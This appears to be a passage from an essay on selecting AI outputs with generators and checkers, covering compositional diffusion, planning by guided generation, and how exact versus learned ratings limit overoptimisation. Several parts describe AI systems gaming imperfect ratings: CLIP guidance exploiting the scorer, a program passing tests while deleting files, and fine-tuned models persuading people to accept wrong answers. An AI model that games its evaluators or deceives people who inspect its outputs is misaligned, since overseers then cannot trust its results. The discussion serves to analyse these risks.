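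*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) tested combinations of separate diffusion models meant to produce outputs outside the training distribution. In one set of tests, the trained models had errors between about 0.8 and 4.7, while a version that used analytic formulas in their place had errors near 0.1. The rule for combining the models therefore worked, and the larger errors seem to come from the trained networks' poor estimates in regions without training data.

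### Planning with a generator

One defender of Grace's analogy proposed a planner that works like guided diffusion. A generator would learn to produce realistic futures, and a discriminator would steer it towards good ones. The results for images suggest that such a planner, if its generator learned from recorded behaviour, could combine familiar pieces in new ways. For example, a robot that has seen one route from A to B and another from B to C might plan a trip from A to C. It would have much more trouble with a plan that needed an action missing from all the recordings.

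A plan made of familiar steps can produce something new. The first aeroplane was unprecedented, but its builders spent most of their time cutting, sewing and bolting. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and people make the right choice at each step half the time. Each choice is common, but the whole plan has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so nobody could find it by sampling complete plans and ranking them.

Gao argued that a typicality constraint would have to apply to plans rather than outcomes, because no system can predict outcomes perfectly. It would then rule out plans too different from anything people have done. His opponent replied that the generator could retrain on its own results, and that people don't seem to find it hard to plan for strange futures. Retraining moves this limit on novelty, but it weakens the guarantee that came from staying close to the original distribution.

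### What a reliable checker adds

An exact test of success removes part of this difficulty. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps, and a generator gets each step right 70% of the time. About one attempt in 1,250 will be correct throughout, even if the training data contained no solution to this problem. With 5,000 attempts and a program that checks every step without error, the chance of finding a correct solution is about 98%. More attempts can only raise this chance, because the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

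Suppose instead that a learned rating accepts every correct solution but also 1% of the wrong ones. Then only about 7% of the accepted solutions are correct. If only one in a million generated solutions is correct, the share falls to about one in 10,000. For most of the accepted solutions to be correct, the rating model has to accept wrong solutions less often than the generator produces correct ones. The rating model therefore has to be more accurate to select outputs that are further beyond what the generator normally produces.

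*GLIDE* also shows that a learned rating can overstate progress. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did, but people preferred the classifier-free pictures. Their judgments imply that a classifier-free picture would beat a CLIP-guided one in about 62% of comparisons for matching the caption and 71% for realism. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used for scoring.

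A system can improve a great deal when the test is exact. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, using the rules to determine who had won, and became stronger than any human player. It retrained on its own exactly scored results, as did the molecule search by Tripp and colleagues, so neither system stayed close to a fixed generator.

That search also showed that an exact checker can miss things that matter, since a correct score didn't guarantee a useful drug. Similarly, a program can pass a perfect test of its answers and still delete the user's files. Limiting the strength of selection therefore still matters for everything the checker doesn't test.

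Photographs, essays and plans for society have no exact checker. Gao thought that even many perfect human labellers wouldn't be enough, because a system could learn to produce outcomes that only look good to the people who inspect them. The experiment in which fine-tuned models persuaded people to accept more wrong answers is a small example of this. Without an exact checker, the further an output goes beyond the generator's ordinary work, the more people have to trust the ratings and the fewer examples they have to test them on.
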